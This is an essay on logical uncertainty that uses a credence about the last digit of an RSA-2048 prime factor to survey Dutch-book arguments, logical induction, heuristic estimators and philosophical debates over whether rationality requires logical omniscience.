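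In the long run, equally many primes end in 1, 3, 7 and 9, so two large primes have 16 equally likely pairs of last digits. Only four of these pairs give a product ending in 7, as RSA-2048 does. With the smaller prime first, they are 1 and 7, 7 and 1, 3 and 9, and 9 and 3. The smaller prime ends in 3 in one of the four, so someone who knows nothing else about the primes should have a credence of about 1/4 in the factor statement. RSA-110, RSA-130 and RSA-155, which mathematicians factored in the 1990s, also end in 7. Their smaller primes end in 3, 3 and 9, but three cases are too few to change the credence much.

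In probability theory, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the factor statement is true, arithmetic proves it, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. Anyone who obeys the rule must therefore be as sure of the factor statement as that 1 + 1 = 2. If the factor statement is false, the same reasoning applies to its negation, so the only permitted credences are 1 and 0. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) makes this point about the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7.

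### The sure-loss argument

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the rules of probability with an argument about betting. Suppose an agent's credence in a claim is the price in dollars at which she would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain would pay $1.20 for both tickets and collect $1 whatever the weather. If an agent's credences break the rules, there is always a set of bets, known as a Dutch book, on which she is certain to lose money.

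Alice's credence in the factor statement also exposes her to a sure loss. She would buy or sell a ticket for 25 cents that pays $1 if the statement is true. If the statement is false, a bookmaker can sell her the ticket, which is worthless in every possible world. If it is true, he can buy the ticket from her and collect $1. The same argument applies to any agent who is unsure about any theorem.

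But the bookmaker has to know the last digit of the prime to choose the right bet, and Alice merely lacks that information. The person who overpaid for the rain tickets, by contrast, had credences that conflicted with each other, and she could have noticed this herself. The philosopher Ellery Eells made this objection in 1990. It shows that a sure loss is evidence of irrationality only if the agent could have foreseen it.

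Alice also has no good way to comply. A credence of 0 would probably be correct, since three of the four possible digits make the statement false. But she would then be willing to give away a ticket on which she has a one-in-four chance of having to pay $1.

Leonard Savage, who did much to develop the theory of personal probability, raised this difficulty in 1967. To comply fully with the theory, a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi must compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. *How to apply Rates of Incoherence to Uncertainty about Logic and Mathematics* (2019) quotes his conclusion that "some departures from theory are inevitable, and some even laudable". It also proposes treating incoherence as a matter of degree, measured by how large a loss a bookmaker could guarantee the person, relative to the stakes. Small departures from the theory then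 count as better than large ones. Alice can't use this measure to choose her credence, however, because whether 0.25 or 0.9 is the smaller departure depends on whether the factor statement is true.

### Looser rules

I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950. He allowed an agent's probabilities to change as a result of thinking, without any new observation, and called such probabilities evolving or dynamic. For example, the result of a chess position under perfect play is already fixed, but a player's probability of winning from it reasonably changes as she examines more moves. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes a remark by Russell and Wefald that dynamic probabilities "cannot obey the standard axioms". One can require an agent to respect only the implications she has found so far, but this leaves her free to assign almost any probability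 to a statement before she has found anything that bears on it.

*Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 2012, reprinted from 1967) starts from Savage's example of the remote digit. Hacking keeps the sure-loss argument but changes the set of possibilities in which the loss has to occur. He counts a hypothesis as possible for an agent if she does not know that it is false, and she may know the premises of an argument without knowing its conclusion. All four last digits are then possible for Alice. A 25-cent ticket on the digit 3 wins in one of these cases, so it is not a sure loss. If she had a credence of 0.3 in each digit, she would pay $1.20 for four tickets, knowing that exactly one will win, and she would violate Hacking's rule.

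The drawback is that the rule places fewer constraints on an agent who has noticed less. Someone who has not realised that the four cases exclude one another could have a credence of 0.9 in each without violating the rule. Models with unrestricted impossible worlds have the same drawback.

In 1983 Daniel Garber tried to solve a different problem, the problem of old evidence, which Clark Glymour had raised in 1980. In standard probability theory, a fact that someone is already certain of cannot raise the probability of anything. Yet astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts by slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, and when Albert Einstein found in 1915 that general relativity accounts for the shift, physicists took this as strong evidence for his theory. Garber answered that the physicists had learned a logical fact, namely that general relativity entails the shift.

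To represent this, he added sentences of the form "A entails B" to the agent's language and treated them as simple sentences that could have probabilities between 0 and 1. The main restriction is that B must be true whenever A and "A entails B" both are. Suppose a physicist's credence in the theory is 0.3. She thinks the theory has an 80% chance of entailing the shift if it is true and a 40% chance if it is false. Her credence that the theory entails the shift is then (0.3 × 0.8) + (0.7 × 0.4) = 0.52. When she learns that it does, her credence in the theory rises to 0.24/0.52, or about 0.46.

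The credence rises only because of the assumption that an entailment is more likely if the theory is true, an assumption Garber's rules permit but do not require. Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, built on Garber's treatment and described the problem as one of new explanations of common knowledge. A more serious limitation is that Garber's agents still know every truth that depends only on "and", "or" and "not". Such sentences can encode the multiplication that yields RSA-2048, so Garber's agent would immediately know the last digit of the smaller prime.

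In 2004 Haim Gaifman limited even this knowledge by assigning probabilities within a finite set of sentences and requiring them to be coherent only with respect to proofs whose lines all belong to the set. If Alice's set contains the four statements about the last digit and the statement that exactly one is true, she can give each of the four a probability of 1/4. If it also contains every line of the division of RSA-2048 by its smaller prime, coherence requires her to give each of the four a probability of 0 or 1. Her probabilities therefore depend on which sentences she is considering, and she may have to revise them whenever she considers more. This is realistic, but the theory does not determine which sentences she should consider.

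Hacking's and Gaifman's rules both allow Alice's credence of 1/4, but they also allow 1/10 for the digit 3 and 3/10 for each of the others. A theory that recommends 1/4 must explain why how often a last digit occurs among other primes should guide her credence about this one.

### Sentences as shares

In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed such a theory, which they call logical induction. The institute wanted one for its research on advanced AI. The theory is about how credences change over an unlimited series of days, and it replaces the bookmaker of the sure-loss argument with a stock market.

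- A deductive process is a program that publishes a growing list of proved sentences. For example, on day n it might list every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.
- The market gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1 on each day. A share pays $1 if the sentence is true. The prices represent the reasoner's credences, so a price of 25 cents for the factor statement means a credence of 0.25.
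- A trader is a program that buys and sells shares. On day n it produces a strategy, and the time this takes must be polynomial in n. The strategy may depend on all prices up to and including that day's.

Garrabrant and colleagues give an example of one day's orders:

| Sentence | Price | Order | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | 90 cents | buy 4 shares | −$3.60 |
| 1 + 1 ≠ 2 | 5 cents | sell 3 shares | +$0.15 |
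| Goldbach's conjecture | 98 cents | sell 1 share | +$0.98 |

The trader pays $2.47 in all. Once the deductive process has settled the first two sentences, the four shares are worth $4 and the trader owes nothing on the three it sold. It owes $1 on Goldbach's conjecture if the conjecture is true, so its profit is $0.53 in that case and $1.53 otherwise. Both figures are plausible values of its holdings until someone proves or refutes the conjecture.

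To define "plausible", Garrabrant and colleagues use worlds. A world makes every sentence true or false, in a way that respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". It is plausible on day n if it makes everything proved by day n true. Many such worlds are impossible, because their contradictions have not yet come to light. Let T1, T2 and so on be a trader's orders on successive days, including the cash, and let W(T) be the value of T in world W. The trader exploits the market if the set of all values

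W(T1 + T2 + … + Tn), for every day n and every world W plausible on day n,

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount, while its gains have no limit. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it, and such a market is called a logical inductor.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader that buys one share a day risks 50 cents a day until the proof appears and then gains 50 cents a day forever, so this market fails the criterion. A trader can also exploit a market through sentences that nobody ever proves. If "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is, ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5 and are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. A market that offered these prices every day would also fail.

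The criterion is far more lenient than the original sure-loss argument. A trader with the right answer about RSA-2048 written into its program can make money from a reasoner whose credence is 0.25, but only a limited amount, because the deductive process eventually proves the answer and the price moves to match. To gain without limit, a trader would have to do this for infinitely many numbers, and no program can store infinitely many answers. It would need an efficient method that gives it an advantage, and a reasoner who keeps losing to such a method is missing something she could feasibly learn.

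### How the algorithm sets the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues require each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices. Without this requirement, it could be impossible to set prices that no trader can exploit, since the traders see the prices before they act. For example, a sentence might be true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. A trader could then profit at any price by buying below 50 cents, when the sentence is true, and selling otherwise. A trader whose orders vary continuously cannot switch abruptly from buying to selling, so if it buys at one price and sells at a higher one, there is a price in between at which it does neither.

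The algorithm uses this in five steps:

1. It lists all the efficiently computable traders.
2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales back a copy's orders if they could lose more than its budget in some plausible world.
3. On day n it adds together the orders of copies of the first n traders to form one "supertrader". It weights the copies so that their combined possible losses are limited even though new traders keep joining.
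4. It searches for prices at which the supertrader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars from that day's orders, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Because the orders vary continuously, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist.
5. It publishes those prices as the credences for day n.

The supertrader's total gain can never exceed 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is $1. If some trader could exploit the market, its possible losses would be limited, so a copy with a large enough budget could place all its orders in full and gain without limit. The other copies could lose only a limited amount between them, so the supertrader would also gain without limit, which is impossible.

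### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that philosophers and mathematicians have wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. They designed the algorithm to have two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved versions of ten others from the criterion. Most of the proofs describe a trader that would exploit any market that lacked the property.

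The simplest result is that every price converges. If the price of a sentence fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could gain at least 20 cents each time by buying at the low price and selling at the high one. The limits also obey the rules of probability. Every theorem has a limit of 1 and every refutable sentence has a limit of 0. If A provably implies B, the limit for B is at least the limit for A.

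Convergence on theorems is not impressive by itself, since a program could achieve it by giving every sentence a credence of 0 and changing it to 1 when a proof appears. The more interesting results concern credences before any proof is available. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no single proof covers all inputs. For each input n, one can prove "the output is 0, 1 or 2" by running the program, but the runs get longer as n grows. A logical inductor's credence in the nth of these sentences on day n still approaches 1, even if the run would finish only millions of days later. The same holds for every sequence of provable sentences that a program can write down efficiently.

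Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy's experience with his fellow mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced formulas without proofs. After Hardy had verified enough of them, he could reasonably trust later ones that he could not prove.

Another theorem applies to sequences with no pattern that an efficient method can find. Suppose all the sentences in a sequence are decidable, a fraction p of them are true, and no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out an infinite selection with a different fraction of truths. Then the inductor's credence in the nth sentence on day n approaches p. If remote digits of pi are as unpredictable as they appear, its credence that such a digit is a 7 approaches 10%.

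This theorem can also produce Alice's 1/4. Imagine a sequence of numbers, each ending in 7 and each the product of two primes of equal length. The numbers must grow too fast for the traders or the algorithm to factor them in time. The nth sentence states that the smaller prime factor of the nth number ends in 3. If the last digits of such primes have no pattern that an efficient method can find, credences in these sentences approach 1/4. Roughly, if the prices stayed near 40 cents, a trader could sell one share of each sentence and gain about 15 cents per share on average.

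Logical inductors are also well calibrated when the proportion of true sentences converges. If an inductor's credence is near 80% for infinitely many sentences in an efficiently computable, decidable sequence, and the proportion of those sentences that are true converges, it converges to a value near 80%. But the proportion may not converge. Suppose a billion sentences in a row all depend on whether one unpredictable digit of pi is even. A credence of 50% in each is reasonable, but either all of them or none of them will be true, so the inductor will appear badly calibrated on them.

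Other theorems show that an inductor's estimates of its own current credences become accurate, and that it comes to treat its future credences as more reliable than its present ones. These results avoid the paradoxes of self-reference because traders' trades must be a continuous function of prices.

### Sentences that the axioms leave undecided

The continuum hypothesis is a problem for a market in sentences based on ZFC if shares pay only when a proof appears. If ZFC is consistent, neither a share in the hypothesis nor a share in its negation would ever pay, so both would be worthless and the two credences would add up to 0. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains how logical induction avoids this. Logical induction values holdings in worlds where exactly one of a sentence and its negation is true, so one of the two shares is worth $1 in every such world.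 The two credences therefore add up to 1 in the limit, although neither share ever pays.

If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, a logical inductor's credence in it converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. How far that value must be from 0 and 1 depends on how complicated the sentence is. The criterion does not determine the limit, so two logical inductors based on ZFC can converge to different credences in the continuum hypothesis without either making a mistake by this standard. Conditioning an inductor on a new axiom gives a logical inductor for the enlarged theory, so if the axiom settles the continuum hypothesis, the conditional credence in the hypothesis converges to 0 or 1.

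The halting statement shows what an inductor can and cannot learn from experience. Suppose that the 215-state machine runs forever and that ZFC proves only truths. Then, for any function f that a computer can calculate, however fast it grows, the inductor's credence on day n that the machine halts within f(n) steps approaches 0 as n increases. So the inductor learns not to expect a contradiction in ZFC within any stretch of proofs it can specify. But its credence that the machine ever halts stays above a fixed positive number.

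Gaifman proposed in 1964 that as a reasoner checks more instances of a general claim, and the checks eventually cover all of them, the reasoner's credence in the claim should approach 1. By this standard, a reasoner who watches a program run endlessly without halting should become certain in the limit that it never halts, so some people would call a logical inductor too cautious. No computable method can satisfy Gaifman's condition and also have credences that obey the rules of probability in the limit, so Garrabrant and colleagues gave up the condition. A logical inductor is not an ideal reasoner even in the limit, because a being who could complete the infinite run would know that the program never halts, while the inductor's credence in that statement stays below 1.

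### What happens on any particular day

All of these theorems are about the long run. Replacing the prices on the first billion days with arbitrary numbers would not affect whether a market satisfies the criterion, because a trader could gain only a limited amount from those days. A logical inductor could therefore have a credence of 0.99 in the factor statement about RSA-2048 for a billion days. The criterion implies that the credence will eventually be close to 0 or 1, whichever is correct. It also implies that credences in an endless sequence of similar statements approach 1/4, but not that they are close to 1/4 by the time the inductor considers a given number.

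The theorems also give no useful estimate of how long learning takes. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* lists this as a gap in the theory, along with the lack of any upper limit on what a bounded reasoner could do. The algorithm is extremely slow because each day it searches for prices that limit the gains of an increasingly complicated supertrader. It also does not prioritize sentences, so it would not devote extra computation to RSA-2048 if Alice had a bet on it. Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

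They regard the number of properties that follow from one criterion as evidence that it captures part of what good reasoning is, much as a single condition about sure losses supports the rules of probability. This is reasonable evidence about the direction in which a good reasoner's credences should move, but much weaker evidence about what anyone's credences should be now, because a reasoner can satisfy the criterion despite a terrible record so far.

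### Judging decisions by their rewards

Alice's credences matter mostly because she acts on them. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar approach directly to decisions. Its agent faces an endless series of choices. Each time, it picks an option, estimates the reward and then receives it. Competing programs, called hypotheses, each recommend an option and promise a certain reward. The agent must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. It must also test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often, and follow those that deliver the high rewards they promise.

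Suppose that every day an agent can take a sure 40 or a bet that pays 100 if the smaller prime factor of a new number ends in 3. One hypothesis always recommends the bet and predicts a reward of 50. When the agent tests it, the rewards average about 25, so the hypothesis loses influence. Another always recommends the sure 40 and correctly predicts a reward of 40. If an efficient factoring method exists, a third hypothesis uses it to recommend the bet only when the prime ends in 3, and the sure 40 otherwise. Its predictions of 100 on betting days are also correct, so the agent has to follow it and earns 55 on average. The agent learns to do this without assigning probabilities to claims about the numbers' prime factors.

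Testing is necessary because the agent learns the reward only of the option it picks, whereas the traders in logical induction can learn from every published proof. The agent loses some reward when a test fails, but if tests become rarer over time, they hardly affect its long-run average. Testing this way is acceptable when the agent can recover from a bad choice, but it would be a poor rule for someone who might be advised to drink an unknown liquid, since one test could kill them.

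The approach has a particular advantage when the outcome depends on a prediction of the agent's choice. Suppose a machine runs a copy of the agent's program and puts $1 in whichever of two boxes the agent will not choose. A logically omniscient agent would know what the program does, and so would know which box holds the dollar. If it always took the box it knew to be better, it would choose the box it does not choose, which is a contradiction. The kind of agent Oesterheld and colleagues describe finds by testing that it gets nothing from either box, so it estimates its reward at 0 and picks one.

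Other players can predict an agent too, so Oesterheld and colleagues also study what happens when several such agents play a game repeatedly. They prove a folk theorem, a game theory result showing that many different patterns of play can be stable. In the prisoner's dilemma, these typically include both cooperation and mutual defection, so their standard alone does not determine how such agents will treat each other. Like logical induction, the standard also guarantees little about any single decision.

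### Estimates from the structure of a problem

Neither of these theories uses the calculation that gave 1/4 for RSA-2048. That calculation treated the last digits of the two primes as independent, then took account of the one known relation between them, that their product ends in 7. It did not rely on a long record of similar bets.

Mathematicians call this kind of reasoning a heuristic argument, and it is a major source of their confidence in unproved conjectures. For example, it can be used to estimate how many ways there are to write 1,000,000 as the sum of two primes. About one number in 13.8 of this size is prime, and 500,000 pairs of whole numbers add up to 1,000,000. If the numbers in each pair were prime independently of each other, both would be prime in about 1 pair in 191, or about 2,620 pairs. But if one number in a pair is odd, so is the other, and almost all primes are odd.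 This doubles the estimate to about 5,240. The actual number is 5,402. The close agreement is partly luck, since the estimate ignores other relations between the two numbers, such as those involving divisibility by 3. The expected number of pairs keeps growing for larger even numbers, so it would be very surprising if some large even number had none. This is a strong reason to believe Goldbach's conjecture, although it does not prove it.

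*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) is part of an attempt to make this reasoning precise. A heuristic estimator is an algorithm that takes a formal description of a quantity Y and a list of formal arguments about it, and returns an estimate of Y. A 2022 proposal suggested that it should follow a presumption of independence, treating two parts of a problem as unrelated unless a relation between them appears in one of the arguments. It should also respect proofs and be linear, so that, for example, its estimate of a sum equals the sum of its estimates of the terms.

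The 2024 paper adds that an estimator should not easily be able to predict its own errors. The idea comes from the law of iterated expectations in probability theory. Under that law, someone who expects her next estimate to be higher on average than her present one should raise the present one now. In the Goldbach example, an estimator that has received the argument about odd numbers should not still return 2,620, because it could predict from that argument that the figure is only about half the true value.

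A heuristic estimator could give Alice a credence about a single number on the day she needs it, which logical induction does not guarantee. But its estimate depends on which arguments it receives. Even if every argument describes a genuine relation, someone could push the estimate far above the true value by supplying only arguments that raise it.

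## Whether rationality requires logical omniscience

Alice's credence in the factor statement is 1/4, and she would struggle to find a better one, but standard probability theory permits her only 0 or 1. Some philosophers conclude that she is not perfectly rational, though blameless. Others conclude that she has made no mistake, so a standard she violates here cannot be a standard of rationality.

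### Why logic might be special

Rationality does not require knowing everything. Someone who has never looked inside a box isn't irrational for not knowing what it contains. Richard Foley objected in 1993 that if perfect knowledge of logic is an ideal, perfect knowledge of everything else is equally an ideal, yet nobody thinks every gap in factual knowledge is a failure of rationality. Anyone who defends logical omniscience has to explain why gaps in logical knowledge are different.

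*Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience* (Smithies 2015) draws on an example from David Christensen's *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004). Kelly knows that anyone near a grizzly bear cub is in danger and that she is near one, but she doesn't connect the two facts. Cherry also knows the first fact, but has no idea where Kelly is. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger, yet only Kelly has reasoned badly, since Cherry could not find out where Kelly is by reasoning better. Christensen argues that eliminating mistakes like Kelly's would, in the limit, make a person logically omniscient.

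Smithies also imagines a demon who deceives someone. If the demon fed her false sights and sounds, she would have many false beliefs but could still be perfectly rational. If he instead made contradictions seem true to her, and she believed them for that reason, he would have damaged her rationality.

Smithies thinks that empirical beliefs get their justification from experience, which can mislead, while beliefs in logical truths get it from the logical facts themselves, whether or not those facts seem true to anyone. He concludes that everyone has conclusive justification for every logical truth, and that no evidence can defeat it. He argues this only for logic but expects it to hold for other a priori truths. If it holds for arithmetic, Alice already has conclusive justification for either the factor statement or its negation, whichever is true.

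This sounds odd, because Alice could only guess which one it is. Smithies answers that having justification for a proposition (propositional justification) differs from believing it in a justified way (doxastic justification). Suppose one person proves a theorem and another guesses that it is true. Both have justification for it, but only the first uses that justification, since guessing could just as easily have led the second to a falsehood. In Smithies's account, a proof lets people use a justification they already had. Most people would say the proof gave them the justification, so the account departs further from ordinary usage than the example of Kelly might suggest.

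### Requirements that nobody can meet

The most familiar objection to this standard is that no human being could satisfy it. Smithies states the argument roughly as follows:

1. If rationality requires logical omniscience, then people ought to be logically omniscient.
2. People can do whatever they ought to do.
3. People cannot be logically omniscient.
4. So rationality does not require logical omniscience.

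Line 3 is hard to dispute. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak considered checking a set of beliefs for consistency by going through every combination of truth and falsehood. He imagined a computer that checked each combination in the time light takes to cross a proton. It would need more than 20 billion years to check just 138 logically independent beliefs.

Smithies therefore attacks the first two lines. People with Capgras delusion believe that an impostor has replaced their husband or wife. They may be unable to give up this belief, but it is still irrational. In one sense of "ought", people ought to meet a standard even if they can't, as a juggler ought to keep the balls in the air, so line 2 is false. In another sense, the one relevant to praise and blame, people ought to do something only if they can, but then line 1 is false. Christensen makes a similar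 point, writing that "we need not grade on effort".

This reply defeats the argument by showing that an ideal may be out of reach, but it doesn't show that logical omniscience is the right ideal. Christensen compares that ideal to perfect chess, which even Garry Kasparov can't play. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, thinks the comparison fails because a chess player has to make a move on every turn, whereas a believer can leave a question alone.

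Gilbert Harman held in *Change in View* (1986) that a good reasoner avoids cluttering her mind with trivial conclusions. Someone who believes that birds fly could infer that birds fly or the moon is cheese, that birds fly or the moon is chalk, and so on without end. Even a person with unlimited memory would gain nothing by adding these beliefs, so failing to infer them doesn't seem to be a shortcoming that needs excusing. This makes Harman's objection to requiring logical omniscience stronger than the objection that people are unable to achieve it.

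Cherniak instead proposed a condition of minimal rationality. To count as having beliefs at all, a person must make some of the sound inferences that seem appropriate in her circumstances, but she need not make all of them, so the condition does not require logical omniscience. If someone drew no conclusions from "it is raining", we could hardly say that she believed it. But the condition mainly determines who has beliefs, and a person can easily satisfy it while reasoning badly, as Kelly does.

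### Dogramaci's solution

Dogramaci uses Harman's idea to explain what Kelly did wrong. He proposes that a person need not believe a proposition that she has no interest in and ought to have no interest in. But she must believe it if she has or ought to have an interest in it and it is a simple or recognised consequence of what she knows. Kelly ought to care whether she is in danger, and it follows in one step from what she knows that she is. Her failure therefore does not support the much stronger claim that rational people believe every consequence, however remote or useless.

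The proposal also targets an assumption that Smithies doesn't argue for, that rationality requires a person to believe any proposition for which she has sufficient justification. Dogramaci leaves open whether people have some kind of justification for every logical truth. If they do, he says, it only permits them to believe those truths, and interest is what turns a permission into a requirement. This goes beyond the objection that "ought" implies "can". Dogramaci denies that even a perfectly rational person would be logically omniscient, because he sees no norm of rationality that requires anyone to calculate faster or produce every possible proof.

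Dogramaci replaces the usual rules of probability with an adaptation of Hacking's proposal that people need to respect only the logical facts they know. He changes "know" to "are in a position to know", since otherwise a person could escape a rule by refusing to believe something obvious. He also gives rules for revising credences by reasoning. For example, Alice is considering four possible last digits for the smaller prime and can know that exactly one is correct. She must use this knowledge to revise her credences until they add up to 1. If someone gives her the prime and she does the division, she must revise her credence in the factor statement to 0 or 1 based on the result.

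Dogramaci thinks the rules about reasoning explain the rules about which credences may go together. A person could reach acceptable credences through bizarre reasoning, and that reasoning wouldn't violate a rule that applied only to the resulting credences.

Dogramaci's solution fits most ordinary judgements, but it relies on an undefined notion of a simple consequence. It also doesn't specify how soon a thinker must believe such a consequence. If a mathematician had to immediately believe every simple consequence that interested her, Bjerring's collapse into omniscience would return for any derivation in which every line interested her. Dogramaci can avoid this by letting her take the steps one at a time, since his rules concern reasoning. But he then needs to specify how quickly she should take them, which depends on how valuable her time is.

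### Lower standards and who sets them

A standard of rationality that allows for human limits has to specify which limits count. In *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, Carr argues that no choice of limits is privileged, and that this is the main reason to study ideal rationality.

Carr starts from a common account of what "ought" means. To say what someone ought to do, we rank the possibilities from best to worst, hold certain circumstances fixed, and pick the best possibilities that remain. At 5:40, Kerry ought to return her library books by 6:00. But if we hold fixed that she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true, and both use the library's ranking. Carr thinks that ideal and non-ideal standards of belief likewise rank beliefs by the same measure, but that a non-ideal standard holds some human limitations fixed.

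It is unclear which limitations to hold fixed. We usually excuse people for slow calculation and forgetting but not for prejudice or overconfidence. All of these are common, and people can reduce any of them with effort, so neither fact explains why we treat them differently. We also hold everyone to much the same standard, however much their abilities differ. Carr concludes that the line between an excuse and a fault depends on convention, conversational context, or both.

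Carr finds convention in the ranking too. Lagrange's theorem states that every whole number is the sum of four squares (7, for instance, is 4 + 1 + 1 + 1). If someone inferred it directly from the axioms of arithmetic, with no steps in between, the inference could never lead from truth to falsehood, yet most people would call it a lucky guess. Following earlier work by Dogramaci, Carr suggests that this is because people want to rely on what others tell them, so they settle on a small set of inference rules that everyone can follow and check. The choice of rules is a convention because other small sets would have served just as well. An ideal reasoner does not have to choose, since it can use every valid rule.

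Carr does not regard this as a reason to abandon non-ideal standards. She claims that only the ideal belongs to the basic nature of rationality, and that a full account of the lower standards also needs psychology and social facts. Even this may be too strong, because once we specify a machine, its environment and what counts as success, convention does not determine which program is bounded-optimal. But Carr's difficulty returns when we try to decide which of a person's limits belong to the machine and which are faults in its program. Even so, a standard does not lose its authority by depending on a convention, just as drivers still have good reason to follow the convention about which side of the road to use.

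Robin McKenna objects to ideal theory on different grounds in his book *Non-Ideal Epistemology* (2023). In *Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory in Epistemology*, McKenna and Dunne trace this objection to the political philosopher Charles Mills, who criticised theories of justice for starting from an imaginary just society. They find that theories of knowledge idealise in four ways, by overlooking psychological limits, differences of power between people, the faults of institutions, and the misinformation around us. The older objections of Harman and Cherniak concern only psychological limits. A logically omniscient person who trusted a corrupt newspaper would still infer everything that follows from its false reports.

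According to McKenna and Dunne, a theory that leaves these things out lacks the means to understand them, and rules that would work in an ideal world may produce worse results in ours. These are good reasons not to use the ideal as practical advice, but they don't show that Alice's credence of 1/4 is perfectly rational, because her ignorance has nothing to do with institutions or misinformation. McKenna and Dunne also report a reply by Mona Simion, who would leave the study of how people actually form beliefs to psychologists and sociologists. She accepts that psychological and sociological findings restrict what people ought to believe, because "ought" implies "can".

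McKenna and Dunne place David Thorstad's *Inquiry Under Bounds* (2024) in the same movement. Thorstad shifts attention from beliefs to inquiry. On his view, what Alice should find out, and how, depends on the likely results of each way of proceeding, so she is right not to spend years trying to factor RSA-2048. But a defender of logical omniscience can agree, since the value of an inquiry does not settle what Alice ought to believe while she has not carried it out.

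### John and the anti-arithmetic drug

Evidence about one's own reasoning casts doubt on the ideal standard, which requires certainty about every logical truth. Chalmers (2012), in *Insulated Idealization and the Problem of Self-Doubt*, describes a drug that impairs arithmetic so badly that any arithmetical belief formed under its influence has at most a 50% chance of being true. John says that 57 + 65 = 122, then learns that someone has given him the drug. It seems irrational for him to remain confident. His credence that 57 + 65 = 122 should be at most 0.5, even though the sum is correct.

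Suppose instead that John learns only that half the patients on his ward received the drug. If he would be certain of the sum without the drug and should have a credence of at most 0.5 with it, his credence should be at most (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75. Recalculating would not help him much, because if he received the drug, it would affect the recalculation too.

The same reasoning applies to people who have no particular reason to suspect a mistake. Christensen pointed out in 2007 that nobody can be completely certain that their reasoning hasn't gone wrong. He imagined having proved a complicated theorem and checked the proof several times. He would be extremely confident but would not bet his house against a nickel that the proof was correct. If the house is worth $300,000, the bet is a bad one as soon as the chance of a mistake exceeds about one in six million. A one-in-a-million chance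 of having taken a drug like John's would be enough, since it makes the chance of a mistake about one in two million.

This conclusion also applies to a flawless reasoner, who might have evidence that she had taken such a drug. The evidence would be misleading, but she should take it into account, as she would misleading evidence about anything else. In another of Christensen's examples, a person who has just proved a theorem hears from a trusted colleague that a friend has been slipping a drug into people's coffee. The drug causes reasoning errors in 99% of those who drink it, and the only change most of them notice is sweaty palms. She has had coffee with this friend, and her palms are sweaty. She may belong to the immune 1%, and her proof may be perfect, but she would be dogmatic to reason that because the theorem is certainly true, she has certainly made no mistake.

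If Christensen is right, ideal rationality does not require certainty in all logical truths. An agent who responds properly to evidence about herself will give some of them a credence below 1, and will therefore violate the standard rules of probability. More reasoning power would not remove the conflict, because her doubt comes from what she has learned about herself, not from an unfinished calculation.

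Smithies agrees that she should not use the dogmatic argument but explains its fault differently. He says she still has her justification for certainty, but evidence of a drug prevents an imperfect reasoner from using it properly. The habits that lead such a reasoner to trust a correct proof would also lead them to trust a mistaken one. This account is plausible for John but harder to accept for a flawless reasoner, who has no such habits. Smithies holds that no evidence can defeat justification for a logical truth, so he must say that she has conclusive justification for believing she made no mistake, whatever her colleague says.

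Titelbaum (2015), in *Rationality's Fixed Point*, gives an independent argument that some a priori justification survives any misleading evidence. His thesis that "mistakes about the requirements of rationality are mistakes of rationality" rests on the Akratic Principle, according to which it is irrational to have an attitude while believing that rationality forbids it. Suppose that rationality requires John to believe that 57 + 65 = 122, but misleading evidence has made it rational for him to think that rationality forbids this belief. He then violates the Akratic Principle if he keeps the belief and the original requirement if he drops it. Titelbaum avoids this result by denying that evidence can ever make such a mistake rational.

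*In Defense of Right Reason* (2012), an earlier draft of Titelbaum's paper, also uses the thesis to defend logical omniscience. But the argument about John assumes that rationality requires him to believe the sum, which is the point in dispute. Those who think the news about the drug changes what rationality requires of John can accept the Akratic Principle, since they think he should give up his certainty. *It's OK to Make Mistakes* (2017) rejects Titelbaum's thesis itself, starting from the ordinary thought that a belief on any subject can be both rational and mistaken.

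The thesis is also very demanding under a bounded standard. If rationality required each person to reason in the way that made best use of her limited mind, working out what rationality required would be extremely difficult. On Titelbaum's view, every false belief about what it required would still be irrational.

### Setting self-doubt aside

Chalmers accepts that John should not be certain, all things considered, but he wants to keep a sense in which ideal reasoners are certain of logical truths, so he separates two kinds of rational principle. John uses ordinary principles of reasoning to get from the meanings of the numbers to the sum. A level-crossing principle constrains his beliefs on a subject according to how reliable he believes he is on it. An insulated idealisation applies the ordinary principles perfectly and sets the level-crossing ones aside.

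Chalmers illustrates this with a character, Achilles, who can enter an insulated mode of thought. In this mode he may believe he is unreliable at arithmetic, but the belief does not affect how he does it. If he is otherwise fully rational, he ends up with at least as many true beliefs as he would have by heeding his doubts, and more whenever those doubts are misleading. Someone who really was bad at arithmetic would do worse in this mode, because nothing would restrain his errors.

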